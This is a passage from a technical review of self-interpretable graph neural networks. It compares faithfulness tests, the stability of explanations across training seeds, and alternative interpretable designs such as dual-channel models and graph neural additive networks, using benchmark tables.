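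The table gives averages over several runs, in per cent. The last three columns give the share of explanations that each test rejected.

| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Explanation AUC | EST | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | – | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR, keeping 1% | 98.0 | – | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | – | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
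| MNIST-75sp | GSAT | 94.7 | 82.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNIST-75sp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 43.2 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Mutag | GSAT | 80.6 | – | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Mutag | SMGNN | 77.9 | – | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR, keeping 10% | 82.5 | – | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | – | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

Some of the models behaved as Theorem 1 allows. In one run on the colour task, SMGNN returned the green and violet nodes for "no" and nothing for "yes". Fid− rejected none of the "no" explanations, while EST rejected 99% of them. In a run of DIR, the explanation was the violet node for "no" and roughly one blue node for "yes". One node cannot show which colour has the majority among dozens, so a model that shows one node and is right 98% of the time must be encoding the result of a count made elsewhere. The theorem does not cover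 DIR, but a very small quota had the same effect.

GSAT's explanations on the colour task were less absurd. In the run that Azzolin and colleagues describe, GSAT showed about one node of the winning colour. A user would learn that colour matters, but not that the model compared two counts.

On MNIST-75sp, SMGNN classified 86.8% of the digits correctly while highlighting background patches, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Its explanation AUC was 43, slightly worse than guessing. Some of SMGNN's scores were so low that no node reached the cutoff of 0.5, so the researchers rescaled the scores in each graph to run from 0 to 1 before choosing the subgraph. The highlighted patches may therefore partly reflect tiny differences between scores. The explanation is still inadequate, because the predictor must have been getting its information from somewhere else.

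GSAT did much better on the same data. It highlighted the digit along with some background, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations.

On Mutag, both models tended to highlight individual atoms, such as carbon, that are weak evidence of mutagenicity by themselves. EST rejected 64.5% of GSAT's explanations, whereas GSAT's explanation AUC was 99.6 in its original experiments. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier test used a different backbone and only mutagenic molecules with a marked group.

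A rejection rate is hard to interpret without the size of the explanation. On the sentiment data, GSAT kept an accuracy of 84.0%. None of its explanations were rejected, but only because it gave nearly every word a score close to 1 and returned the whole sentence. SMGNN was almost as accurate, at 83.0%, and picked out emotional words, with 4.3% of its explanations rejected. DIR highlighted the comma and the full stop for one class, and often highlighted words like "the" for the other.

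### What this means for interpretability without loss

Miao and colleagues claim that GSAT provides interpretation without hurting prediction. Their evidence on accuracy is fairly good. For the explanation, they relied on explanation AUC, which compares the subgraph with what people expect rather than with what the model used.

MNIST-75sp supports the claim best. In the original experiments, GSAT was at least as accurate on it as the opaque GIN, and the later tests found few insufficient explanations. The sentiment data offer much weaker support. In their 2025 experiments, Azzolin and colleagues found that explanations on Graph-SST2 tended to cover the entire graph with nearly identical scores. A model that returns the whole sentence leaves nothing out, so it should lose no accuracy. GSAT reached 79% on Graph-SST2 and a plain GIN reached 79.7%.

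The claim is still unsettled for real molecules. The best evidence that GSAT loses little or no accuracy comes from OGBG-MolHIV, which the 2026 experiments did not include, and the Mutag results are not encouraging.

A high explanation AUC is even weaker evidence when someone else built the model. Azzolin and colleagues found that a developer can deliberately make an accurate model show a convincing but false explanation.

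### The price of closing the leaks

If GSAT's accuracy depends on leaked information, closing the leaks should lower that accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding restricted pooling, exact zeros or both to existing models. They measured faithfulness from 0 to 100 as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is low if either is low. Each table cell gives accuracy, then faithfulness. Motif2 and Motif-Size are artificial data sets with known motifs, and the labels in BBBP record whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier. RAGE is another model that selects a subgraph.

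| Model | BaMS | Motif2 | Motif-Size | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 100 / 35 | 92 / 61 | 90 / 60 | 79 / 27 |
| GSAT, restricted pooling | 100 / 35 | 92 / 63 | 90 / 65 | 80 / 33 |
| GSAT, exact zeros | 98 / 21 | 53 / 24 | 54 / 22 | 71 / 31 |
| GSAT, both | 99 / 24 | 57 / 37 | 56 / 29 | 73 / 33 |
| RAGE | 96 / 33 | 83 / 64 | 74 / 63 | 82 / 33 |
| RAGE, exact zeros | 97 / 46 | 85 / 65 | 78 / 65 | 84 / 46 |

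Restricted pooling raised GSAT's faithfulness on three of the four data sets, although only by 2 to 6 points, and left its accuracy within a point of the original.

With exact zeros, GSAT's accuracy on the two motif data sets fell from about 90% to just over 50%. Accuracy on the training graphs fell just as far, so the model failed to learn the task. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of gradient descent with exact zeros. The graphs still contained the motif, and RAGE became slightly more accurate with exact zeros on all four data sets. Timing may also matter, since Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on Spurious-Motif by deleting low-scored edges after the selector had finished training.

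None of these changes stops the selector from sending a signal. The green node can be the only node with a score above zero and still explain nothing. Azzolin and colleagues note that even if the predictor reads only the explanation, an irrelevant change in the graph may lead the selector to choose a different explanation, which may in turn change the prediction.

Faithfulness also affects accuracy on shifted data. Azzolin and colleagues proved that even when a model selects exactly the part of the graph that stays constant across settings, the rest of the graph can still distort its predictions unless the selected part is strictly sufficient. That may be why the fine-tuned GSAT with a GIN backbone ranked the motif edges in Spurious-Motif well but classified only about 40% of the graphs correctly.

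### Tests that disagree

Doubts about these models' faithfulness go back at least to 2023, when *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* compared the explanations of several models, including GISST, with random subgraphs of the same size. On BBBP, showing GISST only its own explanation changed whether its prediction was correct for 29% of the molecules, compared with 21% for random subgraphs. The runs varied too much to prove that the explanations were worse than random, but they were clearly not much better. GISST did well on BA-2Motifs, where the figures were 14% for its explanations and 32% for random subgraphs.

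The random baseline matters because a good score may not show that the model used its subgraph. ProtGNN, a model that compares graphs with learned examples, scored perfectly on one measure of sufficiency on a small version of Mutag, but so did random subgraphs. The study concluded that it is hard to call such models faithful by design.

The choice of test can also change which model scores higher. In 2025 Azzolin and colleagues compared GSAT with LECI, a subgraph-selecting model designed for distribution shift, on Motif2. When the test both swapped and removed parts outside the explanation, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT 78. When it only removed edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are small, but Azzolin and colleagues also proved that scores from two versions of a test can differ by as much as the scale allows. A faithfulness score therefore can't be interpreted without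 a description of what the test changed.

Some necessity tests cannot detect irrelevant edges added to an explanation. RFid+ removes each edge of the explanation with a fixed probability, so a relevant edge is equally likely to be removed whether the explanation has two edges or 20. Nec removes a fixed number of edges. If it removes one edge and only one is relevant, it will remove the relevant edge half the time in a two-edge explanation but 5% of the time in a 20-edge one. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, RFid+ rose only from 18 to 21, while Nec fell from 54 to 34.

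Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that even "removing an edge" is ambiguous. Suppose a GNN averages the messages from a node's three neighbours, so each has a weight of one third. If a test deletes two of the edges, the remaining message gets full weight, but if it keeps the edges and sets their messages to zero, the remaining message still has a weight of one third.

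Di Mauro and colleagues used a gradient-based explainer to build two rankings of edges, one for each kind of removal, and then tested both rankings under both kinds. For GCN and GATv2, two backbones that rescale messages, the kind of removal used in the test changed how the rankings compared in 10 of 11 combinations of data set and backbone. In nine of them, each ranking did better under the removal used to build it. GIN adds messages without rescaling, and the two kinds of removal gave the same result in all nine of its combinations. These were post-hoc explanations, but the ambiguity applies to any test that removes edges, and it would also affect PNA's averages.

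Many published scores also don't account for how a cut-down graph may look unlike the training data. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* lists 19 earlier evaluations, of which 16 measured sufficiency, and only two of those 16 accounted for this difference.

Another check is to feed a model its own explanation and see whether it selects the same edges again. Tai and colleagues did this on BA-2Motifs with GSAT, SMGNN, CAL and a graph attention network. Some edge scores changed in all four, mainly for edges outside the motif. They argue that the scores of these edges depend on their surroundings, which the first selection has altered. They used the difference between the two sets of scores to lower the scores of unstable edges, which improved the explanations and required 4–6% more computation. However, stability does not prove faithfulness. For example, given only the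 green node, the colour-counting model would find a tie and select the green node again.

### Running the tests on a new model

EST is the most useful test for omitted information, as long as the explanation's size is reported with the rejection rate. Random subgraphs of the same size give a baseline. Increasing the number of draws until the rejection rate levels off also helps, since 50 may be too few for large graphs.

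Counting fragments can expose a degenerate explanation without any perturbation. For each fragment that the model highlights, this test records how often it occurs in the graphs of each class, highlighted or not. If a carbon atom or a comma is equally common in both classes but the model highlights it mainly in one, the selector must be using information from elsewhere to decide when to highlight it. The count should distinguish fragments by their surroundings where these matter, because a nitrogen atom in a nitro group is a different clue from one in a ring.

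When EST rejects many explanations, the subgraphs may be leaving out information the model used, or the deletions may be producing graphs unlike those it was trained on. Repeating the test with lighter deletion helps to separate these causes. GSAT with $r = 0.7$ trains on graphs in which it weakens or drops about 30% of the background, so removing a similar share keeps the test graphs closer to the training graphs. If the predictions still change, the subgraph probably leaves out something the model used.

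## Checking that retraining gives the same explanation

Faithfulness tests examine one trained model. If someone retrains that model on the same data with a different random seed, it may reach the same accuracy but highlight different edges. Post-hoc explanations also vary with the GNN they explain, and building the selector into the model does not remove this variation.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, attribute the disagreement to redundancy, meaning that explanations contain edges the prediction doesn't need. A weak limit on explanation size allows these extra edges, and each training run selects different ones.

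### How a weak limit lets runs disagree

SMGNN, for example, adds a penalty of $\beta$ times the average edge score to its classification loss. In a graph of 30 edges with $\beta = 0.1$, raising an irrelevant edge's score from 0 to 1 adds only 0.003 to the loss. Three such edges add about as much as lowering the predicted probability of the right label from 100% to 99%. The penalty therefore does little to remove such edges, and the random starting weights largely determine which ones remain.

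Suppose each run highlights the six edges of a house motif and four of the other 24 edges at random. Every run can classify the graph correctly, but two runs will share fewer than one of their four extra edges on average, so about a third of each explanation changes with retraining.

A tighter limit would leave less room for extra edges, but the usual way of choosing settings tends to make the limit too weak. In a 2026 paper, Tai and colleagues give two reasons for this. Graphs differ from one another, so a penalty loose enough for those with the largest motifs is too loose for the rest. People also choose the penalty by its validation accuracy, which gives them no reason to remove extra edges that don't lower accuracy.

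To measure the disagreement, Tai and colleagues trained each model ten times on BA-2Motifs and on three sets of molecules (Mutagenicity, 3MR and Benzene). They compared the runs' explanations using SHD, which usually stands for structural Hamming distance. In its standard form, SHD counts the edges that are in one graph but not the other. Identical explanations score 0, and the two runs in the house example would score about 6.7.

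*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, a Papernotes web summary of a later paper by the same team, lists average SHD scores for SMGNN of 10.4 on BA-2Motifs, 16.1 on Benzene and 12.7 on Mutagenicity. GSAT scored 4.6, 6.9 and 10.1, respectively. The summary gives no unit, so we can use the scores to compare models on the same data but not treat them as counts of edges. The summary's explanation AUCs for SMGNN match those in the team's own 2026 tables, which makes its SHD scores more credible.

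### Averaging several models

If the extra edges differ from run to run, combining runs should weaken them. The explanation ensemble therefore combines the edge scores of several independently trained models. In the house example, a motif edge would average 1 over five runs, and an irrelevant edge about 0.17. Keeping only the edges highlighted in at least three of the five runs would leave about one irrelevant edge instead of four.

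For SMGNN, ensembles roughly halved the SHD on all three data sets and raised the explanation AUC on Benzene from 84.4 to 91.4. But an ensemble can't remove an error that all its runs share, such as a tendency to highlight the bonds next to the motif.

An ensemble of five models takes about 400% more computation than a single model, because there are four more models to train and run. It also complicates faithfulness tests such as Fid−, because the averaged explanation does not belong to any single model that could be tested. Tai, Zhou and colleagues address both problems in *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs* by training one model to reproduce what the ensemble agrees on. This removes the extra computation at prediction time, but not the need to train the ensemble first.

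### What a tighter limit does to accuracy

The more direct remedy is a heavier size penalty. The 2026 experiments by Tai and colleagues test its drawbacks fairly cleanly, because two of their models share an architecture and differ mainly in the loss. The model they call GAT trains only to predict the label, and SMGNN adds the size penalty. The table gives averages over ten runs on Mutagenicity, with GAT first and SMGNN second in each cell. GraphSAGE and GatedGCN are two other message-passing backbones.

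| Backbone | Average edge score (%) | Explanation AUC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 88.7 / 20.5 | 91.7 / 98.1 | 93.0 / 89.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 30.5 / 15.3 | 97.3 / 98.4 | 91.3 / 89.7 |
| GatedGCN | 28.5 / 15.3 | 97.9 / 98.5 | 90.6 / 89.9 |

With GIN, the penalty made the explanations much smaller and better, but it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, or more than eight standard errors. The loss was 1.6 points with GraphSAGE and too small to distinguish from chance with GatedGCN. Those two backbones already gave fairly small explanations without the penalty, so it had less to remove.

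Some of the loss with GIN is recoverable. Lowering the scores of unstable edges and retraining only the last part of the network raised SMGNN to 91.2%, but the same treatment brought GAT to 93.3%, leaving a gap of 2.1 points. Someone choosing between these models by validation accuracy would probably pick the one without a size limit, which gives worse explanations.

A very heavy penalty damages the explanation as well as the accuracy. Tai and colleagues fed SMGNN's explanations on BA-2Motifs back into the model and measured how closely changes in an edge's score followed changes in the scores of neighbouring edges. Under weak penalties, the motif edges were largely stable. At the heaviest penalty, where accuracy had dropped to 81%, their scores could depend on neighbouring edges even more than those of irrelevant edges did. Such a heavy penalty can also favour degenerate explanations.

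### Feeding the explanation back

In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) look for instability within a single model. A model is self-consistent if running it again on its own explanation gives the same edge scores as the first pass.

Self-consistency guarantees the kind of faithfulness that Fid− measures, and training relies on this implication. If both passes return the same scores, the predictor receives the same input twice and must make the same prediction. Tai and colleagues state the converse on their project page, that a faithful explanation leads to a self-consistent one. This is not true in general, because two different subgraphs can produce the same label.

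In tests of SMGNN and GSAT on four data sets, most changes between passes were on edges outside the known explanation. This resembles the disagreement between seeds and suggested that making a model consistent with itself would also remove redundant edges.

Their method starts from a trained model and freezes the GNN that computes the node vectors. It then fine-tunes the selector's scoring network and the final classifier with the loss

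$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \eta\,\big|G_S^{(1)} - G_S^{(2)}\big|$$

where $G_S^{(1)}$ and $G_S^{(2)}$ are the explanations from the two passes, the second term adds up the differences between their edge scores, and $\eta$ sets its weight.

Scores near 0 or 1 are the easiest to keep stable, because the sigmoid function flattens out there. A score stays within 0.01 of 1 for any sigmoid input above 4.6, but it stays within 0.01 of 0.5 only if the input falls in a range 0.08 wide. The classification loss keeps the scores of useful edges near 1, and the model's original penalty determines the scores of the others. According to Papernotes, this works best with a moderate penalty, since a very strong one pushes all the edges towards the same score.

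The SHD scores in the table come from Papernotes, and the other measurements come from the 2026 tables of Tai and colleagues. All of them use a GIN backbone. A dash means the table has no value for that entry.

| Model | SHD, Mutagenicity | Explanation AUC, Benzene | Explanation AUC, Mutagenicity | Accuracy, Mutagenicity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 12.7 | 84.4 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| SMGNN, self-consistency | 2.5 | 90.1 | 98.3 | 91.2 |
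| GSAT | 10.1 | 90.7 | 99.0 | 92.4 |
| GSAT, self-consistency | 2.4 | 92.8 | 99.4 | 93.5 |
| GAT | – | 83.5 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| GAT, self-consistency | 0.04 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 93.7 |

On Mutagenicity, self-consistency training reduced the disagreement between seeds by more than three quarters for both SMGNN and GSAT. For SMGNN, it reduced disagreement more than the ensemble did, without requiring five models. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points for SMGNN and 1.1 points for GSAT, but the extra training of the classifier may account for this.

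Better tuning can sometimes improve explanations as much as self-consistency training does. On BA-2Motifs, GSAT's explanation AUC rose from 98.4 to 99.3 with self-consistency training. Tai and colleagues later reached 99.3 without that training by reducing GSAT's penalty coefficient from 1 to 0.05.

Consistent explanations can be misleading, as they were for GAT, which has no size penalty. After self-consistency training on Mutagenicity, its runs agreed almost perfectly, its predictions never changed under Fid−, and its accuracy was the highest in the table. But its average edge score was 99.99%, so its explanation was the whole molecule. Adding a size penalty raised the explanation AUC to 98.3 and lowered the accuracy to 91.2%.

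### Why the second explanation differs

The first pass alters the surroundings of many edges, so their scores can change in the second pass. Motif edges usually stay stable. In their later 2026 paper, Tai and colleagues propose that this is because the model learns to recognise some edges as important or unimportant whatever surrounds them, and scores the rest mainly from context. They present this as a hypothesis. They infer the groups from how scores behave and cannot identify them directly in the model's weights.

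Their remedy, self-denoising, needs no retraining of the selector. If an edge scores $m_1$ in the first pass and $m_2$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.4, and an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its score. The correction can therefore reverse a wrong ranking, but only if the irrelevant edge is less stable than the relevant one.

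With GIN, self-denoising raised the explanation AUC in all 16 combinations of model and data set, by up to 3.9 points. SMGNN's AUC on Benzene, for example, rose from 84.4 to 88.1. That is less than the gain from self-consistency training or an ensemble, but the second pass adds little computation. The researchers suggest 0.5 or 1 as a default for $\eta$. Changing the scores changes the classifier's input, so they retrain the classifier for ten epochs before using validation accuracy to compare settings.

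### Self-reflection on Spurious-Motif

Cai and colleagues' self-reflection method depends on multiplying the scores from successive passes. When they replaced the old scores with the new ones instead, neither accuracy nor explanation AUC improved consistently.

Its gain of up to 9 points in explanation AUC with GIN may come partly from differences between the two teams' training, because the baseline scores match those in the original GSAT paper. Self-reflection alone added about 2 to 3 points with DIR's backbone, for which the same team trained both GSAT and the self-reflection version.

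Fine-tuning for consistency across passes also raised accuracy with DIR's backbone, from 43% to 54% at $b = 0.5$ and from 46% to 58% at $b = 0.7$. These are large gains over the same study's runs of GSAT, but they only bring the model to about the level reported in the original GSAT paper without self-reflection.

Accuracy usually rose over the first few passes and could then decline. With PNA at $b = 0.9$, accuracy jumped on the fourth pass while the explanation AUC fell.

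The method lowered GSAT's prediction score, an AUC averaged over batches, on two sets of real molecules. With GIN on MolBACE, the score fell from 73.8 to 68.3 with self-reflection and to 61.8 after fine-tuning. On MolBBBP it fell from 62.5 to 57.0 and 57.7, respectively. The 12-point loss on MolBACE is large for this field, though Cai and colleagues describe the decreases as small and the data as having little spurious correlation. Repeatedly multiplying edge scores may be part of the cause. An edge that scores 0.7 on every pass falls to 0.34 after three, so a molecule whose label depends on many moderately important bonds could lose most of its signal.

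### How many seeds, and how much disagreement

Five seeds are a reasonable minimum, and they also provide the models for an ensemble. Ten are better if the explanation will decide something expensive, such as which compounds to synthesise. An edge that half of all runs would highlight has a 19% chance of appearing in at least four of five runs, but only a 5% chance for at least eight of ten. The runs should use the same data split and settings and reach similar accuracy, or a badly trained model could cause the disagreement.

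On each held-out graph, we can take the same number of top-ranked edges from every run and find the stable core, meaning the edges that at least four of the five runs include. We can then calculate what share of a single run's explanation belongs to the core. In the house example, this share would usually be about 60%, because the core would contain the six motif edges and each explanation has ten edges.

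This share has no established threshold, but one half is a sensible limit. Below it, most of the edges a user sees would not reliably reappear after retraining, so a single run's explanation is unusable as evidence about the data. The user can show the core instead, or report that the runs do not support a specific explanation. The limit is best applied to each graph separately, because a good average can hide a class of molecules on which the runs disagree completely.

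Agreement also has to exceed chance. Two random selections that each cover 80% of a graph's edges share 80% of their edges on average, so large explanations agree regardless of what the models have learned. Repeating the calculation with random subgraphs of the same size gives the baseline. The average edge score is also worth reporting, since it would have shown immediately that GAT's explanations covered the whole molecule.

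Some disagreement between training runs is legitimate. If a molecule contains two nitro groups and either is enough to make it mutagenic, one run may highlight the first and another the second. Comparing the types of fragment highlighted, as well as the individual edges, distinguishes this kind of disagreement from random extra edges.

When the goal is to explain one particular model already in use, its explanation can be right even if models trained from other seeds give different ones, because those are different models. The second pass, in which the model receives its own explanation, is a more relevant check. If the highlighted edges change in that pass, self-denoising is a first step that takes little compute, followed by another round of faithfulness tests on the corrected explanation.

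## Choosing another interpretable design when subgraphs do not fit

Training a selector several times shows which edges it picks reliably, but this helps little when no small set of edges determines the label. For example, the label may depend on a majority among the nodes or on whether every node has a neighbour. Alternatives include Dual-Channel GNNs, which add a readable rule to the selector; graph neural additive networks, which provide a curve for each node feature; and B-cos GNNs, which break each prediction into terms that add up to it exactly.

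### What a minimal explanation leaves out

Azzolin and colleagues call a subgraph a minimal explanation if the model gives it the same label as the whole graph and gives no smaller subgraph that label. In a motif task, the minimal explanation is the motif itself, but for other labels it can reveal almost nothing about the model.

The proof compares two models. One outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and the other outputs "yes" if every node has a neighbour. When both output "yes", any single edge is a minimal explanation for both, because an edge with its two end nodes meets both conditions. When both output "no", any single node is a minimal explanation. Someone who saw only these explanations could not tell the models apart, even if they saw them for every graph on which the models agree.

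The explanation of a "no" can also identify the wrong part of the graph. Suppose a graph has three nodes and only two of them are joined. The second model outputs "no" because the third node is isolated. But any node is isolated when taken alone, so the selector could just as well show one of the joined nodes.

The size of a sufficient explanation would distinguish the two models, because one edge is enough for the first, while the explanation for the second grows with the graph. A necessary explanation would be large even for the first model. Deleting a few edges from a graph with many leaves the answer at "yes", so only an explanation that contains every edge has any necessity.

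### A selector with a rule beside it

A Dual-Channel GNN has two channels. One is an ordinary selecting model such as GSAT. The other ignores the edges, adds up the node features and applies a linear rule:

$$g_2(G) = \sigma\left(W \sum_{u} x_u\right)$$

Here $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$, $W$ holds the learned weights and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. In practice the rule also has a constant term. If the features mark each node as red or blue, the sum contains the number of nodes of each color. Weights of +1 for red and −1 for blue give the rule "at least as many red nodes as blue". A small network then combines the two channels and outputs how much it relies on each.

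The combining network could make the rule misleading. Suppose the rule channel outputs 0.6 for one red node and 0.9 for three. The combining network could use this difference to apply its own threshold, and the displayed rule would no longer be the one in use. Azzolin and colleagues therefore push the outputs of both channels towards 0 or 1 as training proceeds.

They tested this on TopoFeature, an artificial data set where the label is "yes" if a graph contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. Without the push, accuracy was 95%, but the rule's threshold averaged 0.17 red nodes and varied widely between runs. With it, accuracy was 100% and the threshold averaged 1.23, which is correct because the number of red nodes is always whole, so any number above 1.23 is at least two.

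The dual models used both channels on TopoFeature, and switching off either one reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%. They used only the rule when the task was to tell whether red or blue nodes were in the majority, and only the selector on a motif task. On five real data sets, they scored within two points of the plain selectors. On Graph-SST2, the dual versions of GSAT and SMGNN relied on the rule alone, so adding up the word features was enough to predict the sentiment. That rule is not readable, though, because the features are word-embedding coordinates with no individual meaning.

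The clearest example of a readable rule comes from the AIDS dataset, whose compounds are labelled by their activity against HIV. Azzolin and colleagues added a constant feature of 1 to every atom, so that the sum would include the number of atoms, and called the result AIDSC1. They also penalised the GNNs' weights much more strongly and put a separate penalty on the rule's weights, to keep the number of large weights as low as possible. The table gives F1 in per cent.

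| Model | Plain | Dual-channel | Rule: number of atoms at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 85 | – | – |
| GISST | 68 | 99 | 12.7 ± 0.2 |
| GSAT | 70 | 99 | 13.6 ± 1.4 |
| SMGNN | 68 | 99 | 13.9 ± 3.1 |

The plain selectors had scored 97 on AIDS under ordinary settings, so they lost 27 to 29 points. The heavier penalty applies to the network's weights, not to the size of the subgraph, so this loss does not show that small subgraphs predict badly. GIN selects no subgraph and still lost 11 points. The dual models could avoid the loss by using the rule, which had a lighter penalty. For each model, the averages also leave out one or two of the ten runs, in which the dual version did not choose the rule.

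The better argument for the dual model is that its explanation is correct and easy to check. On the original AIDS data, one run of GSAT reached a perfect F1, probably by counting atoms, but its highlighted subgraphs did not show this. The dual model's rule makes the atom counting obvious, so a chemist can see that the data set is a poor test of chemical knowledge.

Even a linear rule can be misread. In one run of the dual SMGNN, dividing the constant term by the weight on the number of atoms gives a threshold of 22. But the model also learned large weights for three atom types in this run. When those weights are included, the threshold is between 11 and 14 for a molecule made entirely of any one of these types, which agrees with the other runs. Much of the spread of 3.1 in the table therefore comes from leaving out the atom-type weights.

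A selector has the same faults in a dual model as it has alone. On the motif task, SMGNN's explanations were no more faithful than randomly shuffled ones, with or without the second channel. Results under distribution shift were mixed. On the majority task, both dual models scored 99–100% on graphs with 250 nodes after training on graphs of at most 100 nodes. On the motif task with new base graphs, adding the rule raised accuracy by 5 and 17 points in one test and lowered it by 8 and 19 points in another.

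The rule is also very limited because the summed features contain no information about edges. For example, this version cannot express "every node has a neighbour", one of the two rules in the proof above. Adding a feature that marks isolated nodes fixes this, since its sum is the number of isolated nodes and the rule "fewer than one" is then exact. However, this only works if someone already suspects what the label depends on.

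### A curve for each feature

Statisticians have long used generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each input, so that a person can plot every function and see its whole effect. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, extend this to graphs. Their model, GNAN, computes for node $i$ and feature $k$

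$$[h_i]_k = \sum_{j} \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\;\rho\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) f_k(x_{jk})$$

where $x_{jk}$ is the value of feature $k$ at node $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two nodes, and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance $d$ from node $i$. Each feature has its own function $f_k$, and all features share the distance function $\rho$. Both kinds of function are small neural networks with a single input. To classify a graph, GNAN adds up $[h_i]_k$ over all nodes and features and applies a sigmoid.

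Ethanol without its hydrogens is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. Suppose $f$ is −0.5 for carbon and 2 for oxygen, and $\rho$ gives a weight of 1 to the atom itself, 0.5 to atoms one bond away and 0 to the rest. The oxygen adds 2 to its own total. It also adds 0.5 to the middle carbon's total, because that carbon's two neighbours split the weight of 0.5 equally, leaving the oxygen with a weight of 0.25. The oxygen therefore contributes 2.5. The middle carbon contributes −1 and the end carbon −0.625, so the three contributions sum to 0.875.

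The entire model for Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules, fits in one figure with a curve for distance and one bar for each of 14 atom types, plus a constant of −5.67. The curve shows that an atom's influence fades with distance. A heatmap of $\rho$ times $f_k$ shows how much each atom type adds at each distance. Calcium, sodium and lithium raise the predicted mutagenicity most clearly, and nitrogen lowers it slightly.

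A chemist would question the last result, because nitro and amino groups are well-known causes of mutagenicity. An advantage of the design is that a reader can spot such a conflict. But the conflict also reflects a limit of the model, since GNAN has one value for nitrogen whatever the atom is bonded to. Metals are also uncommon in drug-like molecules, so their bars may depend on few examples. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues calculated a confidence band for the distance curve by refitting the model on 200 resampled data sets, and the bars should be checked the same way.

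Each curve in the plots is exact, but it is impractical to read them all when there are many features. PubMed has 500 word features and three classes, which makes 1,500 curves, and the published figure shows nine of the words. Citeseer has even more features, with 3,703.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared GNAN with six opaque GNNs on 13 tasks, and GNAN ranked first or second on nine. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the tasks and ROC AUC for Tolokers, which involves predicting which crowd workers a platform has banned.

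| Data set | GNAN | GIN | Best of the six opaque GNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 72.2 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| Proteins | 73.2 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| PTC | 64.9 | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| PubMed | 86.9 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Cora | 81.1 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| ogb-arxiv | 74.1 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Tolokers | 84.5 | 81.0 | 83.8 |

GNAN did better than GIN on 10 of the 13 tasks and better than all six opaque models on five. Three of those five tasks involved predicting continuous molecular properties. The last column slightly favours the opaque models, because it takes the best of six results. The loss of 3.6 points on NCI1 is about three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

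The Mutagenicity result is less reassuring than it looks because the opaque baselines here may have been poorly trained. The best of them reached only 73%, while a GIN reached 81% on mutagenicity data in Azzolin and colleagues' experiments and 93% in Tai and colleagues'. The teams may have used different selections of molecules, which could also explain the gap.

GNAN cannot express an effect that depends on how features are arranged. Pyridazine, pyrimidine and pyrazine are all rings of four carbons and two nitrogens. The nitrogens are next to each other in the first, separated by one carbon in the second and opposite each other in the third. If the graph leaves out hydrogens, every position in the ring has the same distances to the others, so each nitrogen contributes the same amount wherever it is. GNAN must therefore give all three compounds the same prediction. GIN can distinguish them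 after one round of message passing, because only pyridazine has a nitrogen next to a nitrogen and only pyrimidine has a carbon between two nitrogens.

Graphs with different structures can also have the same distances between nodes. In a triangular prism, each node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance two. The same is true of a graph with two groups of three nodes in which every node is joined to all three in the other group. Only the prism contains triangles, but if all nodes have the same features, GNAN cannot tell the two graphs apart. GIN can't either, so this is no reason to prefer an ordinary GNN.

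An extension called ExtGNAN allows some interactions by giving several features to one network. According to *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (2025), this improves accuracy but loses interpretability at the level of single features. *SuperMAN* (2025) adds that the loss affects only the features in the group, and that the group as a whole remains interpretable. But each group combines features of the same node, such as an atom's type and charge, so ExtGNAN doesn't help with the three rings, where the arrangement of different atoms matters. A purpose-built feature such as "nitrogen next to nitrogen" would help, as it would with the linear rule.

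There is also more than one way to score a node. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) describes GNAN's score for node $i$ as everything the node collects from the graph, including the features of other nodes. In the ethanol example, the middle carbon collects −0.125, because the oxygen's positive effect nearly cancels the carbons' negative one. The carbon's own features contribute −1, which is the better measure of the atom's effect.

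### Predictions that split into an exact sum

Groß and colleagues keep message passing but change what each neuron computes. An ordinary neuron starts with a weighted sum of its inputs, which equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input vector times the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. The B-cos transform has no constant term, fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and raises the cosine to a power:

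$$f(x) = \|x\|\;|\cos\theta|^{B}\;\text{sgn}(\cos\theta)$$

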